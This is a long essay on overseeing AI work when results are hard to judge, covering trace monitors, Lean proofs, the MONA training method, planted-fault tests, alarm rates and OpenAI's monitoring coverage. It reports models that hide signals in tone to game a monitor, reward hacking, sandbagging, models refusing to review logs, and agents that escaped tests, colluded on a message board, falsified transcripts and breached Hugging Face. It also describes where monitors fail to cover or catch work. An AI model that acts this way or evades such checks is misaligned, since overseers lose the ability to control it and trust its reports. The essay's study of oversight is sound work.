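The supervisor can help the readers learn faster when results are available. She could take fifty jobs from last year whose results she now knows, have the readers judge the traces, and tell them immediately after each one whether they were right. She has almost no such results for ten-year forecasts.

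### When the reader is a model

Much of this trouble comes from people having too little time and attention, and using a model as the monitor removes most of it. The model can read all six thousand words of every overnight schedule and check each schedule against a list of forty requirements. When the standard is a stated rule, a monitor can catch misconduct by a stronger model, as GPT-4o did when it caught a stronger model cheating on coding tasks.

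Finding errors requires a standard too. The supervisor can write it into the monitor's instructions, someone can train the monitor on labelled cases, or the monitor may have learned it from textbooks in its training data. A leading model probably knows far more hydraulics than the water manager, so giving it the trace could be a real improvement. But she can't confirm this by reading the monitor's report, which will be as fluent as the trace and no easier for her to judge.

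Anyone relying on a monitor has to test it on cases where they already know the answer. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 this way on nine questions about reasoning traces. In one test, GPT-5.2 read part of a trace by Qwen3-32B and had to predict whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers knew the answer because they had let Qwen continue from the same point 50 times.

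Each excerpt ended just before Qwen stated an answer, so Qwen always seemed nearly finished. But Qwen often states an answer and then goes back to check it, and in one case it checked 13 times without changing its answer. Qwen was about to stop in half the excerpts. GPT-5.2 read the excerpts in full and predicted that Qwen would stop in 97% of them, or 100% after the researchers showed it a few solved examples.

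Much simpler statistical classifiers trained on labelled examples did far better on this test, including one that used only how often certain words appeared. The text therefore contained useful evidence that GPT-5.2 failed to use. Ivanova and colleagues caution that they tried only one model with a few sets of instructions, and a newer monitor might well succeed. Predicting when a model will stop is also a different skill from finding a bad step. But anyone who saw only GPT-5.2's verdicts, without the 50 continuations, would have had no obvious reason to doubt them.

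The water company can build such a test for its pump schedules by collecting old schedules that a simulator or a hydraulic engineer has already judged, and checking whether the monitor picks out the bad ones. The cases should resemble the company's own, because a monitor that finds mistakes in textbook problems may miss a dropped constraint in a network of forty pumps. The monitor should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the schedules, since two copies of the same model could share a misunderstanding.

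The company has no past merger analyses that anyone has reliably marked as sound or unsound. A monitor could still check the figures against the accounts and flag that the neighbour's debts are missing. If it also rates the recommendation as well reasoned, the manager has a second opinion but no way to test the monitor's judgement of mergers.

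## What to use when nobody knows what correct reasoning looks like

The manager could decide not to use a model for the merger, which may be sensible for such a large choice. If she does want its help, she has to change the task or the arrangement until somebody can judge at least part of the work. In Ouchi's four cells, this means moving the check out of the research laboratory's cell and into one where people can judge the steps or the result. The several ways to attempt this all still depend on somebody knowing something about the work.

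### Verifying the result instead of the reasoning

A supervisor who can verify a result doesn't need to understand the reasoning behind it. There are now extreme cases of this in mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polyhedra, or shapes with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. The conjecture held that the number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners of such a shape is at most some polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, because its textbook version moves along edges from corner to corner.

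People had failed for years to solve the problem. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, admits to not having looked at OpenAI's proof, but adds, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." Looking at the shapes wouldn't have helped, because even the smallest one in the proof has too many dimensions. According to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, the number is 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros.

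Lean is a computer language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every inference in a proof. The program uses only the definitions, the permitted axioms and the rules of logic. How the model found the proof doesn't affect the check, even if most of its reasoning led to dead ends.

Some results are easy to verify even without such a program. The Jacobian conjecture implied that a certain kind of polynomial function can always be reversed. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* describes a counterexample short enough for one social media post, a function in three dimensions that meets the conjecture's condition but sends several points to the same place. A mathematician can confirm this by doing the algebra and substituting the points.

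### What people still have to check

A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

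People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem easier than intended would be more dangerous, because the proof would be accepted and look like a success. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated statement after the Riemann hypothesis when it states something else. A user can even redefine the natural numbers, so that a familiar-looking theorem is about different objects.

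Sometimes the checked statement is narrower than the paper's main claim. OpenAI published about 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena reports that in around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is a more careful example. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI said that the proof doesn't cover its other result, that there are infinitely many counterexamples.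 The formal proof also takes a different route from the lead paper, so mathematicians still have to examine the paper's argument.

Checking a statement can take a lot of work. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. The mathematician who writes the blog Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked them all, and considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably have left a gap in the list and made the theorem false.

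Somebody must also run the checker. When Anthropic asked the same mathematician to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician's computer ran out of memory. The check was possible only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different worry in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but, not having studied the proofs, calls this "basically an appeal to authority". This is a real loss for someone who wants to understand mathematics, but a supervisor who only needs to know whether a theorem is true loses much less, provided the authority is a program whose rules other people can inspect.

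The substitute therefore requires an exact statement of success and a way to test for it before the decision. The water company has both for its pump schedule, because the pressure limits are numbers and a simulator can check this afternoon whether the schedule meets them. It has neither for the merger. Lean could confirm that the merger would save money if certain costs fell by a fifth, but not that the costs will fall. The company will need ten years to find that out, and even then nobody will know how it would have done alone.

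She could ask the model for predictions that can be checked sooner, such as the neighbour's repair bill next quarter. This would move a small part of the work into the boutique's cell, where results are measurable. But a model that forecasts repair bills well may still judge mergers badly, and she would be relying on a substitute measure, much like the patent counts Ouchi warned against.

### Splitting the work into steps people understand

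If the result comes too late, another option is to arrange the work so that people can judge the steps. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the best-known case for this in 2022, when they explained the approach of their organization, Ought. They place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers optimize outcome-based systems as a whole for good final results, whereas they build process-based systems on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps".

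Their main example is reviewing scientific literature, such as to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. Ought suggests a procedure along these lines:

1. Make the question precise, including the kind of supplement and the benefit hoped for.
2. Search for studies that might answer it.
3. For each study, ask whether it addresses the question, covered similar people, used a randomized trial and has an acceptable risk of bias.
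4. Discard the studies that fail, and combine the rest into an answer.
5. If none are left, relax the question and start again.

Nobody can easily verify the final answer, because one person's health after taking iron proves very little. But a competent reader can judge whether a study used a randomized trial. The procedure makes much of the work more like work in the tin can plant, where supervisors know what each step should be.

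Stuhlmüller and Byun want to build AI this way both because results for long-range questions are scarce and because doing so removes a measure the system could game. They expect a powerful system optimized to score well on some measure to eventually raise its score by bad means if those are easier, for example by interfering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that process-based systems face strong competition. A developer can almost always improve a system's result on one measure by tuning the whole system for it, but the system's understandable parts then stop doing the jobs people assigned them. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that an advanced process-based system would reject such changes to itself, because one of its parts would check whether every component still had a clear role.

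A reader of the post doubted that anyone would build in such a rule, because the people running the system would be under heavy pressure to get better results. The reader thought a better reason for optimism was that separate parts can be cheaper, since a company can train one good general vision component and use it in many different robots. This may keep the parts separate, but it gives the company no particular reason to make them understandable.

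A more basic objection is that a list of readable steps shows what the model proposes to do, but the model may do a great deal of unseen computation before writing each one. A model with a bad aim could choose steps that serve that aim and still make each one look reasonable. Ought's answer is to limit the unseen computation in each component. This could work well for a literature review, because the individual steps are modest. On a harder problem, the limit might prevent the model from having the idea that people wanted its help with.

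Nobody knows whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them among workers who each contribute a small part without knowing the whole problem. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session on AI safety, calls this the central question and mentions a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs, even though strong players helped to coordinate them. This is only one game against an exceptional opponent, but it suggests that many small contributions don't always add up to expert judgement.

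OpenAI had a model summarise a book by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries until one was left. People could check each stage against a manageable amount of text. Most of the final summaries were good, but they could miss the overall plot, which no single passage contains.

The merger has the same weakness. The manager could split it into the neighbour's debts, the state of its pipes, the legal obstacles and the likely savings, and find a competent person to check each. Those checks would be useful even if the model did the work as a single task. But somebody would still have to weigh uncertain savings against an uncertain repair bill, and splitting the task further only moves that judgement to another step. To use this substitute, people have to know which parts matter, how to check each one and how to combine them.

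### Approving steps in foresight

A supervisor who can't say which step is correct may still have a reasonable opinion about whether a proposed step would help. Ought sketched a business adviser based on this idea. The adviser would imitate decisions that looked good in advance to a person with AI tools for evaluating them, instead of learning from a company's later profits.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method addresses cheating that takes several steps, where an early action looks harmless but helps the model later in a way that nobody notices.

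Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because a reward at the end strengthens the actions that led up to it. In simplified form, it trains the model to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + overseer's approval

Training then works as follows:

1. The model takes an action, which might be writing a summary or a set of software tests.
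2. An overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. Training strengthens or weakens that action according to the estimate and any immediate reward, and ignores all later rewards.
4. The model takes its next action, and the overseer judges that one in the same way.

Training never credits an action with a payoff that comes later, so it gives the model no incentive to prepare for a trick that only the model understands. The model can still learn long plans, because the overseer looks far ahead and approves of actions that prepare for later ones.

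Farquhar and colleagues tested this with invented loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Another model penalised any summary that alluded to nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the rewarded decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time, but was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

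Each decision earned 1 point if it matched the data and lost 1 if it didn't. A model that used only cash flow could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, two applicants were identical except that one was Welsh and the other English, and each had $355 left after expenses. The model praised the Welsh applicant's finances but warned that the English applicant had very little disposable income.

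The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left everything else unchanged, its performance stayed about the same, but the other model's fell sharply, so nationality was influencing only the other model. Both had received the same supervision. The difference was that under MONA, the reward for a decision couldn't shape the summary that came before it.

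This is impressive because nobody had to notice the hidden signal to prevent it. A person reading the summaries one at a time would probably have found each one reasonable. But the experiment is small, with two steps and a dishonest shortcut that the researchers built in.

The method works only if approval is a prediction. In another version, the researchers gave each summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model and based approval on how well that copy's decision scored. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

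### What an approver can't foresee

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A human approver would have given it a low score, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. In Go, that would be only a drawback, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a high-scoring move the overseer doesn't understand could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the reward, and the overseer may have no way to tell which.

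Most of what an approver misses will be less spectacular. Suppose a model has spent a week on the merger and proposes asking the neighbour for the maintenance records of one pumping station. This could be the most useful request of the project or a waste of time. An approver who hasn't read what the model has read can't distinguish it from other sensible-sounding requests. If she reads everything first, supervising the project could take almost as long as doing it. Exploratory steps are especially hard to approve because their value depends on what they turn up.

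Farquhar and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people can usually evaluate a plan more easily than they can make one. The model can explain its proposal, and during training the overseer can take as long as necessary to judge it. A developer could commission a research team or set up a prediction market, where people bet on how useful an action will be. But an explanation gives the model another chance to mislead the overseer. Traders in the loan experiment might also have spotted the hidden nationality and bet that the summary would earn a high reward, without telling anyone why.

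In theory, an overseer doesn't have to be the best at the task. The researchers prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect from that point on, MONA produces a model that earns at least as much as the expert, because the model picks the action from which the expert would do best. But somebody must be able to estimate that reward. For the merger, a confident estimate would be no easier to check than the model's recommendation.

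A developer would probably train another model to give the approval, and there is little evidence yet on how well this works. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests it in a simple simulated game from the original study. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in a second. In the original results, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of games. Agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In Heath's best run with a learned approver, the agent never cheated either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

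Heath thinks the player was mainly undertrained, which is plausible because this run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. The result is weak evidence of how a well-trained approver would perform, but it illustrates why the absence of cheating isn't enough, since a model that achieves almost nothing has few opportunities to cheat.

A model trained with MONA may also still have long-term aims of its own. To predict what an overseer will approve, the model has to form expectations about the future, and it could come to prefer some futures to others. Training would remove such a preference if it lowered the approval of the next step, but not if it usually raised it. Farquhar and colleagues say only that their method removes one incentive to cheat. They advised against using it on early 2025 systems, when developers could still detect and fix most cheating,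 and proposed it for later systems whose cheating people can't detect.

With foresight approval, a supervisor judges whether each next step seems useful instead of judging a whole plan. This helps if her judgments are better than chance. If she can't tell useful steps from useless ones, she will approve whatever sounds sensible, and the model will learn to produce sensible-sounding steps whether or not they are useful.

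### Getting help from critics and debates

A supervisor can also keep the same task and get help judging the work. An AI critic can point out specific faults in it. In a debate, two models defend different answers and criticize each other's arguments, and a person decides which answer is right. In both cases, the models find the faults and the person only has to decide whether each reported fault is real.

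This could have saved the pump schedule. The manager missed the dropped constraint in six thousand words, but if a critic had written that the hill district was missing from the pressure calculations, she could have searched for its name. In a debate about the merger, mentioning the neighbour's debts would help the model arguing against it, and she could check them in the accounts. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so honest arguments tend to win.

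She still needs to be able to settle the narrow point in dispute. If the models disagree about whether a debt exists, a document can decide the matter. If they disagree about how much weight to give the debt compared with a possible saving, she has two fluent arguments instead of one and is no better able to judge between them. Critics and debates can therefore move errors into a cell where she can judge the steps, but they help much less with poor judgement.

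Sandwiching is one way to test such help. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than the people supervising it but less than a group of experts. The supervisors do their best with the help available, and the experts then check their results. *AGISF Week 4* describes a 2022 sandwiching experiment in which non-experts worked with a chatbot on multiple-choice questions. Their results were generally good, but they were highly confident in some false answers.

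Because the chatbot acted as an assistant, the experiment doesn't show whether a second model arguing the other side would have corrected that confidence. In more recent tests of critics by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly good at finding the first wrong step in math olympiad solutions, while weaker models accepted almost everything. A supervisor using one of the weaker models as a critic would have received very few objections and might have taken that as approval.

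Sandwiching needs experts who know the answers, so nobody can run it on a ten-year forecast. Researchers can instead test critics on harder and harder questions with known answers. That is better than no test, but they must still assume, largely without evidence, that the results carry over to questions nobody can answer yet.

### Shaping the model's values

Ouchi's research laboratory relied on its scientists' shared values, and developers attempt something similar when they train a model to have good dispositions.

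OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has moved in this direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

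Ouchi argued for relying on values where rules are inadequate, and a similar argument applies to models. Nobody can list the correct steps for assessing a merger, but a model that cares about its user's interests might mention an awkward debt even if no rule requires it. It might also admit that it can't tell whether the merger would succeed, which could be the most useful part of its assessment.

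Good values don't supply missing knowledge. A conscientious scientist can spend ten years on an idea that turns out to be wrong, and a well-meaning model can leave a district out of its calculations. Values protect most against misconduct, somewhat against carelessness, and rather little against honest misjudgement.

The comparison also fails at the level of the group. A laboratory has many scientists, and one who cares about evidence may notice that a colleague doesn't. If a company runs a thousand copies of one model, they all have the same dispositions, so if training went wrong, every copy may share the flaw. Ouchi's clans also need stable membership, but developers often replace their models, and a customer who has learned to trust one version has to start again with the next.

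Nobody can yet confirm that a model has acquired the values its developer intended. A laboratory director can't prove that a scientist has the right values either, but can judge from years of shared work, the opinions of close colleagues, and a lifetime's experience of people. A model has been trained on many descriptions of good character, so it can produce the right words whether or not good values guide its behavior.

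In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It still didn't mention it, probably because earlier training had made it reluctant to. But it kept hiding clues to nationality in the tone of the summaries and using nationality to decide who got a loan, so the earlier training had changed what the model said without making its decisions fair.

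The researchers could see this only because they had invented the applications and could change an applicant's nationality while keeping everything else the same. The water company can run similar tests for particular influences, such as the chairman's known wish for a merger, but it has no comparable test for whether the model cares about the company's interests in general. Until one exists, a developer's published values give the manager a reason to expect less misconduct, but not a way to judge whether the merger is a good idea.

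## Test whether the arrangement is oversight or ritual

By now the water company might have a manager reading the merger analysis, a hydraulic engineer reading the pump schedules, and a second model scanning both for misconduct. The company can test how well each reader tells sound work from unsound work by comparing how often that reader approves each kind.

### What an approval changes

Suppose the model writes 1,000 pump schedules, and 100 of them contain a fault that would leave some district short of pressure. If the manager and the engineer each read them all, both would approve 95% of the sound schedules, but the manager would approve 93% of the faulty ones and the engineer only 20%.

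| | Manager | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound schedules approved, out of 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Faulty schedules approved, out of 100 | 93 | 20 |
| All schedules approved | 948 | 875 |
| Faulty share of approved schedules | 93 / 948 = 9.8% | 20 / 875 = 2.3% |

If nobody checked the schedules, 10% would be faulty. The manager's reading would lower that to 9.8%, which is hardly worth her time, while the engineer's would remove most of the faulty schedules.

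The calculation works for any rate of faults:

odds of a fault after approval = odds before × (approval rate for faulty work / approval rate for sound work)

Here the odds before the approval are 1 to 9. The ratio in brackets is about 0.98 for the manager and 0.21 for the engineer. At a ratio of 1, the company would learn nothing about the work from an approval, and the check would be a pure ritual. The manager would also get close to zero on Guan and colleagues' monitorability score, which multiplies the rates of correct flags and correct clearances.

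She would reject 52 schedules, but 45 of them would be sound. Someone who rejected 52 at random would catch about five faulty ones, compared with her seven, so the number of rejections is poor evidence that a reader can tell good work from bad.

A reader's ratio also applies to only one kind of fault. The same manager might approve just 5% of the schedules whose trace describes faking the pressure check.

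### Planting faults

The company can't calculate these rates from ordinary work, because it doesn't know which faults its readers missed. It can plant some instead:

1. Choose old jobs that a simulator or an independent expert has confirmed to be sound.
2. Copy some of them and put one fault into each copy.
3. Have the model continue from the altered step, so that the rest of the trace is consistent with it.
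4. Mix the altered and unaltered jobs into the reader's normal queue.
5. Record the verdict and the reason for it, then remove the job before anyone acts on it.

The test has to record the reader's reason for each rejection, because a reader who rejects a schedule for an imaginary problem hasn't found the planted one. It also has to include unaltered jobs, to expose a reader who would catch every planted fault by rejecting everything.

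Each kind of fault needs its own set of test cases. For misconduct, the tester could add a remark about inventing pressure readings and delete the simulator run from the action log. For errors, the tester could give the tank the wrong height, confuse two units or drop the hill district. Some faults should contain no suspicious sentence, since a reader who notices strange remarks may still miss an omission.

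Readers shouldn't know which jobs are tests or when a test is under way. Airport security similarly uses software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The company can tell its staff that it runs such tests from time to time, which seems fairer than keeping them secret. It should also plant faults sparingly. A reader who finds a fault in every fifth schedule will stay more alert than one who normally finds nothing for months, so frequent faults would make the test overstate her performance.

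METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses a related design to test models as monitors. The agents work on software tasks that would take a person between 2 minutes and 4 hours. In some runs they also pursue a second task that they are supposed to hide. The monitor gives each run a probability of misconduct, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs trigger an alarm. Fixing this rate keeps a monitor from scoring better just by flagging more runs.

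### How many faults to plant

Suppose the engineer catches all 60 planted errors. If she really missed 5% of such errors, the chance of a perfect score would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

With 95% confidence, her miss rate is therefore below about 5%. When a reader misses nothing, dividing 3 by the number of planted faults gives roughly the same limit. If there had been 20 faults and she had caught them all, her miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. She would have to catch about 300 without a miss to bring the limit down to 1%. If she had missed one of the 60, the limit would be just under 8%.

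All 60 faults should be of the kind the company wants to know about, because a mix of 20 cases of misconduct, 20 errors and 20 poor choices wouldn't establish a 5% limit for any of them. The faults should also vary, because 60 schedules that all omit the hill district would mostly test whether the engineer remembers that district.

A perfect score applies only to faults like the ones the tester thought of. Testing with real faults from past jobs helps, but someone already noticed those, so they are probably easier to find than average. A sensible company would use both kinds of fault, and would occasionally have an expert spend a full day checking a few ordinary jobs that the reader had approved.

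The result also won't stay valid for long. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed research on ways of overseeing AI. They conclude that current methods depend on conditions that are likely to erode unless people act to preserve them. The company should therefore repeat the test whenever it re-rates its tasks.

### Where nobody can plant a fault with confidence

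In a ten-year policy forecast, a tester can plant an invented source or a misread statistic. To plant poor judgement, the tester might make the model give more weight to migration than to birth rates, but someone would have to know that this made the forecast worse. If experts split evenly on the question, a reader who misses the planted "fault" may agree with half of them, and the reader's score would measure how closely their opinions match the tester's.

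Gross lapses are an exception, because nearly everyone would agree that a merger analysis is defective if it never mentions the other company's debts. The water company could plant sixty omissions like that and learn whether the manager notices them. But it would learn little about close decisions, such as whether likely savings justify a known debt.

A test could still expose the check as a ritual. The company could ask the model for two analyses of the same accounts, one recommending the merger and one opposing it, each as polished as possible. It would give each analysis to a different group of comparable readers and ask them whether to follow the recommendation. If both groups said yes equally often, the company could learn nothing from their approval about which recommendation was better. A preference for one side wouldn't show that the check works, because the readers might have good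 judgement or might just like mergers.

### When faults are rare

A monitor with good detection can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 trace in 1,000 contains misconduct, and that a monitor catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 2% of innocent traces. In 100,000 traces it would raise

100 × 90% = 90 correct alarms

99,900 × 2% = 1,998 false alarms

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, would be correct. The person investigating them would find nothing about 22 times for every real case, and might reasonably start to dismiss alarms after a quick look. Real misconduct might then be missed even though the monitor had flagged it.

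A second check on the flagged traces helps a great deal. If it had the same two rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 real cases and about 40 false ones, so about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be right. But the company would catch only 81% of the misconduct instead of 90%.

The two checks are probably not independent, especially if both are models. METR used AI agents to help investigate about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, at a cost of roughly $400,000. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Two reviewers with that habit would tend to clear the same bad transcripts.

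Hall and Thompson also tested AI auditors on METR's collection of agent logs, in which people had labelled the misbehaviour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning, so these cases were close to planted faults. Two of the newer models tested, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. A supervisor should check for refusals before relying on a monitor, because a refusal is easy to mistake for an absence of alarms.

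OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on these tests, cites about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. So 40% of alarms were correct, ten times the share in the calculation above. That share depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is, so a company can't assume the same share for its own work.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable where someone has to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A supervisor who knows both error rates can estimate the number of faults from the number of alarms, without knowing which alarms are real. This estimate is unreliable when faults are very rare. In the example with 100,000 traces, the monitor would flag 2.00% if there were no misconduct and 2.09% if there were 100 cases. A small error in the assumed false-alarm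 rate would be larger than that difference.

### Coverage, detection and time to act

Even a correct alarm achieves nothing if it arrives after the harm, and a monitor can't raise one about work it never reads. The chance that an arrangement stops a fault is

coverage × detection × timely intervention

Coverage is the share of faults that occur in work the monitor reads. Detection is the share of those faults that reach a person or program able to act. Timely intervention is the share of detected faults that somebody stops before they do harm.

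OpenAI's October 2026 design for monitoring its own models passes internal traffic through four automated layers before people respond. The layers address the false-alarm problem, but each can also discard a real case. If each layer passed on 95% of the real cases it received, only about 81% would reach a person. A planted fault should therefore count as detected only if it reaches a person.

*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates of coverage for an earlier version of the system, from July. About 99.2% of internal traffic through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used stronger models through another internal route, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty.

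If detection is 90% and responders act in time in 80% of cases, the system would stop 54% of faults at 75% coverage, 68% at 94% and 71% at 99.2%. At 75% coverage, improving detection from 90% to 99% would raise the total only to 59%, less than extending coverage to 94% would.

These figures are based on the assumption that a share of traffic contains the same share of faults, but misconduct can be concentrated in a small part of the work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives an extreme example from a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. No model had solved 198 of them, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. A monitor that happened to skip them would have read 78% of the tasks in the test and missed nearly all of the ones discussed on the board.

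OpenAI measures detection by running the system on recorded incidents and on simulated attacks, a form of planted-fault test. It also audits current internal traffic, where it can find faults that nobody thought to simulate. Outsiders can also look for ways to evade or disable a monitor, as Rein and Kaufman did during three weeks inside the company (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes where each of its approaches falls short.

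The time available to respond depends on the fault. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. An hour is quick enough to stop an intrusion that takes days, but much too slow to stop a command that deletes a database.

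OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, acknowledges this limit. The monitoring it describes runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before anyone flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. A company needs to check fast and irreversible actions before they happen. Codex has an optional mode in which another model reviews certain commands before they run and can block them or ask the user.

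The pause rule is a good idea because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure. But it also makes false alarms more disruptive. If 96% of alarms were false and many took longer than 30 minutes to resolve, researchers would keep losing work unnecessarily and would soon press for a higher threshold.

### Would trace monitoring have stopped the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, agents taking OpenAI's 898-task cybersecurity test escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that if its newer trace monitoring had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the physicist Barak Shoshany instead cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring are "disproven".

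Henry replies, correctly, that monitoring can't have failed if nobody had switched it on. OpenAI had concentrated its trace monitoring on internal coding work, so coverage of this test was effectively zero and the outcome is not evidence about detection.

Other evidence suggests detection would have been fairly good. OpenAI later read the traces and found that the models were very explicit about trying to deceive the automated grader. It saw little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers, and says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors would read. But according to Henry, METR judged that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

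OpenAI's claim also has a hindsight problem. The company says it made its retrospective reviews better at finding this type of behaviour after learning what had happened. If the same knowledge shaped the new monitor, then success on this incident is weak evidence that the monitor would have caught the behaviour without that knowledge. A fairer test would run a monitor designed before July on the original transcripts, mixed with many innocent ones.

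*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that found a general way to cheat within four hours and then worked for days to get the scorer to accept it. A day's warning would have given someone prepared to act enough time to intervene.

But OpenAI had already received warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call had the power to stop the test but decided they didn't need to. Like the engineers who had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, they misjudged how serious the problem was.

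A trace monitor would probably have detected the activity, and its alert might have been more persuasive because it could have quoted the agents' plans. But preventing the breach would still have depended on how the staff responded, and the June decision is a reason to doubt that they would have responded differently. The new pause rule addresses this weakness more directly than a better monitor would.

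A company can also test that part by sending the people on call a realistic alert about a planted fault, without warning them, and recording whether they pause the work and how long they take. Sixty such drills would be disruptive, but even five could reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to stop an experiment.

### Signs that a check has become a ritual

Many organizations will never run a full planted-fault test, and people outside them usually can't, but they can still look for signs of ritual. Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Power argues that auditors often examined an organization's system of controls instead of its work, and that organizations reshaped their work to make it easy to audit. When an audit missed something important,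 the usual response was to demand more auditing.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two ways a policy can lose its connection to its purpose. An organization may adopt the policy but not carry it out, much as Meyer and Rowan described, or it may carry out the policy faithfully without anyone knowing whether doing so achieves the goal.

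A trace monitoring policy is neglected if, for example, a reader approves six thousand words after ten seconds. Anyone with access to the system's records could discover that. The water manager followed her policy faithfully and read every word, so an inspector who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

Several signs should make a supervisor suspicious:

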